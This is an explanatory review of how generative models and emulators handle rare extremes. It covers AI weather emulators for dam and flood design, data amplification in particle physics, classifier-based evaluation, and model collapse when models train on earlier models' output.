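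Threshold choice explains part of the difference from earlier work. Within the same emulated data, the number of positive shape parameters fell substantially as the threshold rose. In *An Evaluation of Block-Maximum-Based Estimation of Very Long Return Period Precipitation Extremes*, Ben Alaya, Zwiers and Zhang (2020) report a similar decline in a physical model. They pooled 35 simulations of 1951–2000 from a Canadian regional climate model, 1,750 years in all, and the average shape parameter over North America fell as they lengthened the blocks from one year to 20. The decline in ACE2 therefore need not be an artefact of machine learning.

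The regional model also shows that the bias can go in either direction. Fits to annual maxima overestimated the rarest rainfall at one location. At another, in the Pacific Northwest, they seemed to underestimate it, and the fitted shape parameter rose with block length. With 50 years of data, a statistical test rejected the fitted curve in 13.4% of grid cells, so an engineer with a real record of that length would usually see no sign that the curve fit poorly.

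None of this rules out a fault in ACE2. Paciorek and Cooley say that its rainfall may have a lighter tail than real rainfall, and they mention its known tendency to smooth weather maps. A useful test would be to fit 83-year stretches of ACE2's emulated weather in the same way as ERA5. A mismatch would suggest a fault in the emulator, but a match would be evidence only about the moderately rare events that both contain. A comparison like the PlaSim experiments could show whether emulation thins the far tail, but it isn't possible for an emulator trained on ERA5.

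Estimated upper limits are questionable even for temperature, where negative shape parameters are normal. Risser and colleagues note that temperatures in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave went well above the limits that extreme value analysis had derived from the region's climate records.

### A worked return level

An invented grid cell shows what is at stake. Suppose that its threshold is 100 mm of rain in a day, the scale σ is 20 mm, and 499 days exceed the threshold in 10,560 years. The yearly rate of exceedance is λ = 499/10,560, or about 0.047. Rearranging the generalized Pareto formula gives the depth expected once in T years:

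x = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

For T = 100,000, λT is about 4,725. With ξ = 0.1, the bracket is 1.33 and σ/ξ is 200 mm, so the depth is 100 + 266 = 366 mm. With ξ = −0.05, the bracket is −0.345 and σ/ξ is −400 mm, so the depth is 100 + 138 = 238 mm.

| Shape ξ | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 130 mm | 170 mm | 206 mm | 238 mm |
| 0 | 131 mm | 177 mm | 223 mm | 269 mm |
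| 0.1 | 134 mm | 194 mm | 270 mm | 366 mm |

The three curves are within 4 mm of one another at the 100-year return period, but at 100,000 years the highest is more than 50% above the lowest. The negative shape parameter implies an upper limit of 500 mm, which is too high to matter for most designs.

Now suppose the emulator's shape parameter is −0.05 and the real one is 0.1. An engineer who designs a dam for 238 mm of rain believes that much falls once in 100,000 years, but it falls about once in 4,000. If the same error applied to all 16,000 dams, and each failed when its design rainfall was exceeded, about four would fail each year instead of one every six years.

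### Certainty about the emulator

The engineer could not detect the emulator's error from the usual standard errors. With 499 exceedances and a shape of −0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the 100,000-year depth runs from about 203 to 273 mm, which excludes the true value of 366 mm. Running the emulator for 100 times as long would shrink the margin from 35 mm to 3.5 mm, but the interval would still be centred on 238 mm. The formula accounts for how well the sample determines the emulator's tail but omits the difference between that tail and the real one.

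Real observations could reveal the error only slowly. Distinguishing a shape parameter of 0.1 from one of −0.05 at two standard errors takes about 180 exceedances, or some 3,800 years of records at one site. Pooling records from many sites would shorten that time only somewhat.

In Paciorek and Cooley's study, the standard error was generally below 15% of the estimated rainfall, even for 100,000-year values, and below 5% for temperature in almost all cases. They present this as enough for many uses and say explicitly that it assumes a realistic emulator. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026), which suggests the method to NOAA, calls this a "critical assumption". The comparison with emulated 1,000-year and 10,000-year values supports the statistical method, but it can't test the assumption because both sets of values come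 from ACE2.

Even as a measure of sampling error, the figures are probably too small. The calculation treats the wet days within a year as independent, though one storm can produce several of them. It also treats the 10,560 years as independent, though they repeat the same 22 years of sea temperatures 480 times. If the worst floods in some region depend on an ocean pattern that didn't occur between 2001 and 2022, no number of repeats will produce it. For temperature, the intervals also leave out the error from ACE2's weak memory of dry soil.

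The size of the grid cells also limits how a dam designer could use the results. Half of the high-hazard dams in the United States have catchments smaller than 20 km², while an ACE2 cell covers roughly 9,500 km² at Denver's latitude. A cloudburst that overwhelms a small dam could barely raise the cell's average rainfall.

Comparing two models gives a sense of the missing error. For the summer of 2023, Risser and colleagues fitted extreme value distributions to ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble and extrapolated to the 99.9th percentile. The 95% intervals were wide, about 3 °C on average, but across 30% of land the 7,424-member AI ensemble was still hotter than the extrapolated range. Both systems started from the same weather, and the AI model was trained on ERA5, which comes from the same family of ECMWF models.

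Risser and colleagues have more confidence in the AI ensemble because it covered more of the temperatures that occurred. They also note that the AI model receives no information about the state of the land, whereas ECMWF's model simulates it. One summer of data isn't enough to tell which model's tail is right, but the disagreement shows that the choice of model can matter more than the statistical uncertainty, even when the interval already looks wide.

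### An event set for the Elbe

Insurers face a similar problem with floods, because the worst losses come from storms too rare and widespread for the record to cover. They therefore estimate losses from event sets, which are large catalogues of synthetic storms and floods. *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk* (Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI-generated event set with one built by an established industry method. Most of the team works for the flood-risk firm JBA, and two members work for NVIDIA.

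The study covers winters in the basin of the Elbe, which flows through the Czech Republic and Germany. Its AI system, PrecipHENS, uses 14 of the separately trained networks from the heat ensemble that Risser and colleagues studied. A separate network estimates rainfall from the simulated winds, humidity and other variables. The researchers took eight starting dates in November 2023, made nine slightly different versions of the atmosphere's state on each date, and ran all 14 networks from each version. This produced 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 simulated winters in 112 hours on one graphics processor.

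The industry benchmark, as Ashcroft and colleagues describe it, reshuffles past winters to make 1,000 new ones. For each extreme storm in a reshuffled winter, it shifts where the storm begins and draws a new severity. It then simulates rain at the other places based on how extremes have occurred together in the past.

Both catalogues reproduced the general pattern of winter rain and how the link between extremes weakens with distance. PrecipHENS was slightly too dry in the wettest areas and produced too many one-day wet spells, which matters because floods on large rivers often follow prolonged rain.

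The benchmark overestimated extreme rainfall, and more so at longer return periods. Ashcroft and colleagues suspect that it repeats the rarest observed storms too often. If a 1-in-500-year storm fell within the 44-year record, reshuffling would put about 23 versions of it into 1,000 winters instead of the expected two. PrecipHENS was closer to the historical estimates for return periods of 2 to 10 years and scattered around them at 20 to 100 years.

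At the longer return periods, the AI estimates tended to be too high where historical extremes were mild and too low where they were severe. An over-smooth emulator would produce this pattern, but so would chance. Some places have severe 100-year estimates only because a rare storm happened to hit them during the 44-year historical record, and even a perfect emulator would give lower estimates there.

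All these estimates came from curves with the shape parameter fixed at zero, so the comparison couldn't detect a difference in shape. A referee suggested extending it to return periods of 500 and 1,000 years, since there were enough simulated winters, but the published version stops at 100 years, far short of the return periods used for dams.

The researchers also measured the variety of storms. They reduced each day of extreme rain to two numbers that describe its main spatial pattern, plotted the days on a grid, and counted the occupied squares. PrecipHENS filled 80.9% of them, the benchmark 50.1% and the historical record 18.8%. The historical record would fill fewer squares anyway because it covers 44 winters rather than about 1,000, so comparing the two synthetic catalogues is more informative. Among the benchmark's eight closest matches to a severe storm of December 2023, seven had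 almost the same footprint as the real storm, while PrecipHENS's closest matches varied more. Impossible storms would add variety too, and Ashcroft and colleagues caution that the count doesn't measure plausibility.

### What one model can confirm about another

The three datasets in the Elbe study are not fully independent, because they all rely on ERA5. The networks in PrecipHENS learned from ERA5, and the benchmark reshuffles ERA5. The "historical" rainfall comes from applying the rainfall network of PrecipHENS to ERA5's other variables, not from gauge readings or ERA5's own rainfall. The researchers did this so that differences would reflect the method of generating weather and not the source of the rainfall data, which is a sensible way to compare methods.

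The cost is that any error common to all three disappears. If models A and B share an error s and have separate errors a and b, the difference between them is

(s + a) − (s + b) = a − b

If the rainfall network underestimates every severe storm by 20%, the historical reference, the benchmark and PrecipHENS will all be too low by about that much and will still agree with each other. Only a comparison with measured rainfall could reveal the error.

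The study uses river gauges in a way that may hide such an error. The group converted the weather into river flow with a simple model of soil, snow and runoff. They fed this model the network's historical rainfall and adjusted it to fit measured flows. If that rainfall was too low, the adjustment could compensate by letting more of it reach the river. The flows from PrecipHENS matched the historical pattern well, with a small low bias, but the historical flows used as the reference also came from the adjusted model. The benchmark produces only rainfall, so the study did not compare the two methods for floods.

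Combining each of the 1,008 winters with 43 different initial states of the soil and rivers gave 43,344 seasons of flow. This is a fair way to study how wet ground affects a flood, but it doesn't add new storms. All the simulated weather started from conditions in one week of November 2023, which the referee thought unnecessarily narrow. The atmosphere's starting state has little effect after a few weeks, but Ashcroft and colleagues found signs that the winters varied too little over longer periods, and they expect more varied starting dates to help.

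At Dresden, PrecipHENS gave a narrow confidence interval for extreme rainfall that lay entirely within the much wider historical interval. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but the historical interval is so wide that many wrong estimates would also have fallen inside it.

Disagreement between the models was more useful because it led the researchers to a specific weakness in the benchmark. The benchmark repeats rare storms, and the way the method works offers a clear explanation. But the researchers could use the historical data to judge which catalogue was closer only where there were enough winters, and a closer match at 10 years doesn't mean PrecipHENS is more accurate at 1,000.

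In the journal's published review of *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk* (2026), the same referee asked how anyone could know that the system generates thousands of "right answers" and not "wrong answers". The referee would trust a physical model more on this point because it solves the equations of motion. In the final version, Ashcroft and colleagues call physical realism in long AI-generated sequences an open research challenge and ask for help from specialists in weather systems.

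The National Academies would apply the same scrutiny to physical models. Their report describes model errors as "much more difficult to characterize" than sampling error, and recommends a formal evaluation before NOAA bases any safety standard on simulations. Modellers would first reconstruct the most extreme storms on record and compare the results with radar and rain-gauge data. They would then check the frequency of extremes by storm type and whether the models produce them for the right physical reasons. The plan also calls for several different models, so that engineers can see how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. For a dam, the spread among those estimates would be a more realistic margin of error than any one emulator's confidence interval, though still too narrow if the models share a fault.

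## Particle physics and the worth of a synthetic sample

Dam engineers have no trusted source of extra storms to check an emulator against, but particle physicists can simulate more collisions when they need them, using programs built on well-tested theory. These simulations take a lot of computing time. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, note that one experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider spent half of its processor time on a single simulator, Geant4, during the collider's second run.

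Physicists therefore train generators on a modest number of simulated collisions, or "events", and use them to produce many more. The simulator can also supply a very large test set, so they can measure what the generated events are worth.

### A hundred points and two humps

*GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) defines an amplification factor for a generator that learns from n real events and then produces an unlimited number. The factor is the number of real events that would describe the true distribution as well as the generated ones do, divided by n. If the factor is below 1, a physicist would do better to use the training data directly.

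Their first test used an artificial distribution made of two bell curves, centred at −4 and 4. They drew 100 points from it and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates samples and a second learns to tell them from the training data. To score the output, they divided the line into q intervals that each hold an equal share of the true distribution and calculated

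error = (1/q) Σ (xⱼ − 1/q)²

Here xⱼ is the share of generated points in interval j. A sample of n real points has an expected squared error of (1/q)(1 − 1/q)/n in each interval, so a generator's error can be converted into the number of real points that would give the same error. With q = 10 intervals, each interval holds 10% of a 100-point real sample, give or take 3 percentage points. A generator that is typically off by 1.5 points is worth 400 real points, because halving the error takes four times as much data.

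For comparison, the group also fitted a formula of the correct form, with five unknown numbers, to the same 100 points.

| Intervals | Worth of the fitted formula | Worth of the GAN's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 300 points | about 150 points |
| 20 | about 500 points | almost 300 points |
| 50 | about 1,000 points | about 500 points |

The information gained per generated point falls quickly. According to the textbook *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), the first 100 generated points carried as much information as 100 real ones, but the next 900 added only as much as another 100 real ones. The error stopped falling between 1,000 and 10,000 generated points.

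The gain is larger with finer intervals because the raw counts are noisier and the generator smooths them. With 50 intervals, each holds only two training points on average. In a five-dimensional version with 500 training points and 7,776 boxes, the gain reached a factor of about 25.

But fine boxes do not test the far tail. The 7,776 boxes came from dividing each direction into six, so the outermost slice in each direction held a sixth of all events. Even the last of the 50 intervals held the top 2%. In a two-dimensional version, Butter and colleagues saw the largest improvement where the data were dense.

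### Photon showers

A photon that hits a calorimeter, an instrument for measuring energy, sets off a shower of particles that leaves energy in many cells. Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (2022), in *Calomplification*, trained a generator on 1,000 showers simulated with Geant4, used it to produce a million more, and compared those with 218,000 other Geant4 showers. They kept the task simple, with 10 by 10 pixels per shower and the same energy and angle for every photon.

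The million generated showers captured fine detail in the distributions of total energy, peak energy and energy per pixel as well as at least 50,000 simulated showers would, which is 50 times the 1,000 used for training. The factor was above ten for a shower's centre of gravity. Coarse features such as an average showed no gain. A network can fill gaps in a distribution, but if the training showers happen to be slightly too energetic on average, the generated ones will be too.

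Watts and Crow propose that the factor has a ceiling of roughly √n for n training events, which is 10 for 100 events and 32 for 1,000. The photon result slightly exceeds it. Their derivation assumes that no generator can resolve finer detail than a histogram of the training data justifies, so the ceiling is better read as a rule of thumb than as a proof. They also amplified twice, first from 500 points to 2,000 and then further. The total useful gain was about 22, or √500, so the second round behaved as if it had started from 500 points. By that reasoning, the size of the original real sample limits a generator trained on synthetic data.

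### The limit on information

*Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar, 2020) gives the example of collisions simulated with a top-quark mass of 173 GeV that happen to fit 175 GeV equally well. It argues that a generator trained on those events can never show which mass was used, because a simulation at 175 GeV could have produced the same training set and therefore the same generator.

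The general argument follows the chain from the physical quantity θ to the training data, the trained generator and the synthetic data. Each link depends only on the one before it, which implies

I(θ; synthetic data) ≤ I(θ; training data)

Mutual information, written I, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Random error in the training data becomes a fixed error in the generator, and drawing more samples from the generator does not change it. This applies to both common and rare events.

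Matchev and colleagues also give a proof that does not use information theory. Training a generator and sampling from it is one way to analyze the training data, so it cannot outperform the best possible analysis of those data.

This is compatible with a factor of 50, because few analyses are the best possible. The interval test compares the generator with raw counts, which do not use the fact that neighbouring intervals usually have similar densities. An analyst who fitted a smooth curve to the same events could get some of the gain without synthetic data. Matchev and colleagues accept that generated events can help an analysis that wastes information. A forecast model that overfits forty years of weather also wastes information, which may be one reason the more diverse weather of 11,000 emulated years helped.

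### When the assumptions are true

A generator's output combines the training data with the assumptions built into its design. Bieringer and colleagues attribute amplification mainly to the assumption that physical distributions are smooth, and mention symmetries as another possible source. If such an assumption is true, it adds information that the training sample does not contain. A physical law built into a weather emulator can do the same.

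Matchev and colleagues object that many smooth curves fit the same data, and that smoothing picks one of them with no guarantee that it is the right one. This matters more in some parts of the distribution than in others.

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, give a simple case. The data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst knows everything except the mean μ, which has to be estimated from the sample. For a region that holds a share p of the distribution, the amplification factor is

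G = p(1 − p) / (dp/dμ)²

where dp/dμ is the rate at which the region's share changes as the mean moves. They work this out for values between 0 and 0.5 and get 70. The table applies the same formula to other regions.

| Region | True share | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 19% | 70 |
| Above 3 | 0.13% | 69 |
| Above 4 | 0.003% | about 1,800 |

The factor is largest in the far tail, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. Almost all of that gain comes from the assumption that the distribution is normal. If the true distribution instead has the same mean and standard deviation but a heavier tail (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), values above 4 occur once in about 560 draws, while the fitted curve predicts one in 32,000. A sample of 100 points would contain no such value 84% of the time, so the data would seldom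 reveal the mistake.

Neural networks rely on much weaker assumptions than this formula. But where they have no examples, their design still determines their output, and there is usually no reason to expect that output to match the true tail.

### Estimating the factor without a huge test set

Matchev and colleagues point out that an amplification factor is of little practical use if measuring it takes a huge test set, because anyone with such a test set could use it in place of the generator. Bahl and colleagues therefore estimate the factor from disagreement between networks. They train several networks on the same data, or repeatedly draw one network's parameters from a range of plausible values, and measure how much the share of generated events in a region varies. If that share has variance V, and the region holds a fraction p of the n training events, the factor is p(1 − p)/(nV). For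 example, a region with 5% of 1,000 training events has a sampling error of 0.7 percentage points. If the standard deviation across networks is only 0.4 points, their output in that region is worth about three times the training data.

The group checked this on points scattered around a ring, divided by radius into 20 layers that each held 5% of the points. In the second layer from the inside, the estimated factors agreed well with the true ones, at 2.6 in two dimensions and 1.9 in four. In the outermost layer, the factor was below 1 in two dimensions and close to zero in four, so the generated data there were worth less than the training data. The method correctly predicted this failure.

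It can also be too optimistic. For the 18 layers between the innermost and outermost, taken together in four dimensions, it gave a factor of 2.8 when the true factor was about 1.3. Networks with the same design and training data can share an error, which then doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

The realistic test used 500,000 simulated collisions that each produced a pair of top quarks. Only 0.08% of these events had pairs with a combined mass of 2 to 2.2 TeV. In that range, a standard network had a factor below 1. Two networks with the symmetries of special relativity built in had higher factors, one of them above 1. A stricter comparison, using every measured property, gave 0.06 for the standard network and 1.7 for the best one. This supports the view that a true physical symmetry adds information. Over all events, however, all three networks were far below 1 on the stricter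 comparison.

The gain at high mass is consistent with the failure at the edge of the ring. The high-mass range still contains about 400 training events (0.08% of 500,000), and there are training events on both sides of it, so the network can interpolate. A 40-year weather record offers neither advantage for a 1-in-1,000-year storm.

### Asking a classifier

The stricter comparison uses a classifier test, in which a second model learns to tell real examples from synthetic ones. Evaluators usually score this model on examples it has not seen. One common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on real examples and its accuracy on synthetic ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

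If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both kinds and gives an example x a probability D(x) of being real, then

real density / synthetic density ≈ D(x) / (1 − D(x))

This ratio shows which kinds of events the generator produces too often or too rarely. The classifier can also use all the variables at once. On the two-dimensional ring, a test of the radius alone suggested that the generator amplified its data, but a classifier that also used the angle showed no gain.

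A classifier that fails to separate the two sets may be weak or have too few examples. A generator that copies its training data can also pass. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, balanced accuracy barely changes when the tail is missing. It can't exceed (1 + d)/2, where d is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so if a synthetic sample lacks only the values above the 99.9th percentile, the score is at most 0.5005.

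### Late flights

The classifier test in *TailBooster*, the study of generated flight records, shows how much testing the whole dataset can dilute the tail's effect on the result. The study used about 61,000 flights to and from New York State airports in January 2023. The table gives its separability score, the average of balanced accuracy and the F1 accuracy measure, with and without the separate generators for extremes and the filter for implausible records. Lower scores mean the generated data is more realistic.

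| Records tested | Ordinary generator | With separate generators for extremes |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Extreme arrival times | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Extreme time in the air | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The score for late arrivals and other extreme arrival times fell by 0.30, but the score for all flights fell by only 0.10, and part of that drop came from removing implausible records of every kind. Neither overall score was good, but even a good overall score could mask poorly reproduced extremes. Extreme arrival times make up 9% of the real flights. If a generator reproduced the other 91% perfectly and a classifier still distinguished real extremes from generated ones with an accuracy of 0.88, the accuracy over all flights would be about 0.53, which looks excellent.

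The tail did improve, but somewhat less than the headline figures indicate. F1 depends on the ratio of real to synthetic records, which differed between the two tests. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.65 for extreme arrival times. These extremes are also fairly common, since a flight counts as one if it arrives about an hour late. Resemblance between real and synthetic extremes also does not show whether they occur at the same rate, and they made up 9% of the real records but nearly 15% of the improved synthetic set.

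The study also tested whether the data help to predict extreme delays. Six prediction methods had errors 29–57% lower when trained on the improved synthetic data than on ordinary synthetic data. All six did even better when trained on real extremes alone. Adding synthetic extremes to the real ones seemed to reduce the errors further, from 12 minutes to 4.5 with one method. But the paper describes splitting only the real dataset into training and test parts, and the combined set contains all the real flights. If the models trained on flights that were also in the test, that further gain is unreliable.

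### Tails that change during training

The tail of a network's output distribution can also change while the overall quality of its output barely does. One group of climate researchers found this with emulated cyclones, and *Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation from financial risk. Training rewards a model mainly for matching common cases, so rare ones provide little guidance. Randomness in the last training steps then strongly affects the tail, and one checkpoint, or saved version of the model, may cut the tail short while another invents extremes.

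Small errors in probability also matter more in the tail, where the density is low. An error in probability shifts the estimate of a percentile by that error divided by the density at that point. In a normal distribution, an error of 0.1 percentage points moves the median by 0.0025 standard deviations and the 99th percentile by 0.037, about 15 times as much.

Zhao and colleagues propose drawing samples from several checkpoints of one training run and pooling them. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the mean squared error of an estimated tail probability is then

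b² + σ²/K

where b is the bias that all the checkpoints share, σ² is the variance of their individual errors, and K is the effective number of independent checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar errors, so K is usually smaller than the number in the pool. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, ten checkpoints count as about four.

The group reports much lower errors from pooling checkpoints than from using a single one, on both artificial data and NASDAQ share-trading data. However, pooling does not reduce b. If every checkpoint makes severe losses too rare, the pooled estimate will be stable but wrong. Comparing checkpoints is still an easy check, because a tail estimate that changes from one to the next is clearly unreliable.

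### Treating synthetic records as real

In the review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, three biostatisticians at Harvard warn that analysing synthetic records as if each were a real observation can bias results and understate uncertainty.

The second problem can be large. Suppose an analyst has 100 real values with a standard deviation of 1, fits a normal distribution to them and generates 10,000 synthetic values. The usual formula gives the synthetic mean a standard error of 0.01. But the fitted mean already has a standard error of about 0.1, because it was estimated from only 100 real values. A nominal 95% confidence interval calculated from the synthetic values would therefore contain the true mean only about 15% of the time.

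One established remedy is to release several synthetic datasets, each generated with parameters drawn at random from the values that the real data support. In the example, the means of these datasets would differ by about 0.1, showing uncertainty that a single dataset would not show. But the remedy covers only uncertainty about the parameters. If the true distribution had the heavy tail described above, values above 4 would still be far too rare in every dataset.

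When the real data remain available, the review describes combining them with the synthetic data, calibrating or weighting where necessary. Analysts often generate only the rare cases, such as patients with an unusual side effect. A long-established method called SMOTE does this by interpolating between real rare cases that resemble each other. It can make a classifier more sensitive to such cases, but it can't produce a value larger than any in the data. The extra cases, like the heat waves that AI+RES selects, need weights or a later correction for the downstream model to give correct probabilities.

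## Models trained on the output of earlier models

In most of the cases so far, researchers trained a generator on a simulation or on observations and used its output once. Developers of language and image models may not be able to limit themselves to a single use, because they collect training data from the web, which now contains a great deal of generated text and images. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) examines what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. In the early stage of the resulting decline, which the paper calls "model collapse", a model loses the tails of the original distribution. In the late stage, the output barely resembles the original data and varies little.

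### Why rare cases go first

Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training data. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. A model trained on a sample without the event gives it a probability of zero. If each later model learns only from the previous one's output, the event never returns. An event that survives the first generation has a similar chance of being lost in the next.

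The table shows the chance that an event has disappeared, with 1,000 samples per generation.

| Original probability | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 97% | 98% |

Over many repetitions of the whole process, the average frequency of the 1-in-1,000 event stays at 1 in 1,000. After ten generations, the event has vanished from 84% of the repetitions, so it must be about six times too common, on average, in the rest. Even when a rare event survives, its frequency can therefore be badly wrong.

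A model that fits a smooth curve can give some probability to events it has never seen, so a gap in one sample does less harm, but the curve itself changes from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the last one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a percentage fall has more effect than an equal percentage rise. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original variance. After t generations of n samples each, the typical variance is roughly e^(−t/n) times the original.

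With 100 samples, the typical standard deviation falls to 0.95 of its original value after ten generations and to 0.60 after a hundred. With 10,000 samples, the variance takes about 7,000 generations to halve. The theorem holds for any sample size, but a developer with plenty of data would hardly notice this effect over a few generations.

### Faster losses in language models

Shumailov and colleagues also ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability. The first model scored 34. Without any original data, later models scored 20 to 28 points worse, and the ninth-generation model continued a passage about church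 towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Collapse made the generated text more typical on the whole and removed real rare cases. But later models also wrote some false rare cases, which the first model would almost never have produced.

Along with finite samples, another cause was the researchers' use of beam search to generate text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods produce too much common text even if the model is perfect. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes a similar bias in image generators, whose users often trade variety for quality through settings such as guidance.

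Medical findings can disappear from a model's output within a few generations. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 216,307 radiology reports. They started each new generation from the original GPT-2 and trained it only on reports generated by the previous one. By the fourth generation, none of the sampled reports mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture, while pneumonia and other common findings remained.

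Chance is unlikely to explain why rare findings disappeared. In later tests the group used 5,000 reports per generation. At that size, a finding present in 1% of reports would have less than one chance in 100 million of disappearing within four generations through sampling alone. The cause is more probably how the models learned or generated text, so generating more reports would not be expected to help. When the group raised the number from 10,000 to 25,000, the decline continued.

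### Replacing real data or adding to it

In these experiments, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real and generated data are more likely to accumulate. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model estimates d coefficients from T examples with noise of variance σ². Each model supplies the labels for the next round's examples. The expected error after n rounds is

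replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round i, the new data make up 1/i of the training set, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The group also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

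| Training data | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing size | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all outputs | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the same inputs recur in every round, and that nobody selects the data. Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with it. The group trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Error on withheld stories rose when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the old. A model that generates molecular structures behaved similarly.

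Face generators did less well, and their error still rose, though slowly, even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its average error stays bounded, but a model can meet that definition and still lose rare details.

Accumulation also prevents the normal distribution from narrowing to a point. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the expected variance then levels off at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times its original value, where n is the number of samples per round. That is 98% of the original variance for 100 samples and 84% for ten.

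*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can perform worse than one trained on the real data alone, even when its error is bounded. Accumulation also protects only the rare events in the original sample.

### Fresh real data

New real data can bring a lost event back. Suppose again that each model copies the frequencies in its training data and trains on 1,000 examples, a fixed share of which are new real observations. The table shows how often a 1-in-1,000 event would be missing from the training data in the long run.

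| Share of fresh real data | Event missing |
|---|---|
| 0% | always |
| 10% | 67% of generations |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 37% |

Including a small share of real data makes the loss of the rare event temporary, and making half the data real works nearly as well as using only real data. But even a wholly real dataset lacks the event more than a third of the time, because 1,000 examples are too few to include it reliably. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that recursion alone does not determine collapse. The quality of the first model, the share of real data and the sample size all matter.

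In the radiology study, mixing in 25%, 50% or 75% real reports slowed the decline, and larger shares slowed it more. Adding real data to generated chest X-rays also reduced a growing bias towards male patients, whose share rose from 53% to 70% over four generations of purely synthetic training.

Counting rare cases may not be enough to detect a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each round used 128 examples, some real and some from the previous generator, and they deliberately disturbed some of the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

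The disturbance moved some ordinary images across the classifier's boundary and scattered genuine bags away from the centre of their category, and the two effects offset each other in the count. An emulator could similarly produce the right number of "extreme" storms by pushing ordinary ones just over a threshold while no longer producing the most severe type.

Zhang and colleagues define failure as losing at least half of the typical bags. In one setting with strong disturbance, somewhere between 72 and 112 of the 128 examples had to be real to keep the risk of failure after six rounds to 20%. That is a much larger share than the 10% that largely protected OPT-125m, which started with general knowledge of language and was judged on average text. No single share of real data is safe for every model and every part of a distribution.

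### Verifiers that can check the answer

An alternative to adding real data is to filter the generated data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show how much a good filter could help. They trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a problem with exactly known answers. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But the network could not reliably pick out the accurate candidates, and the candidate it gave the highest probability was accurate in only 19.2% of cases.

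The group also derived a condition for success. Suppose that a generator labels a share p of examples wrongly, and that a verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

If the verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, then with unlimited data the downstream model is perfectly accurate when the generator is wrong less than 75% of the time, and always wrong when the generator's error rate is higher. The proof covers two equally common classes and a linear classifier, and assumes that the verifier judges each example independently.

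Rare cases can fall on the wrong side of the threshold even if the average is safe. If the verifier cannot distinguish correct examples of a rare type from incorrect ones, ψ equals φ and the threshold for that type drops to 50%. The downstream model could then learn the rare cases backwards while learning the common ones correctly.

Code and mathematics suit this approach because they can be checked without relying on another model. A compiler rejects programs that break the rules of the language, tests show whether a program gives the expected results, and a formal proof checker accepts only valid steps. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and a valid proof may prove a different statement from the one intended.

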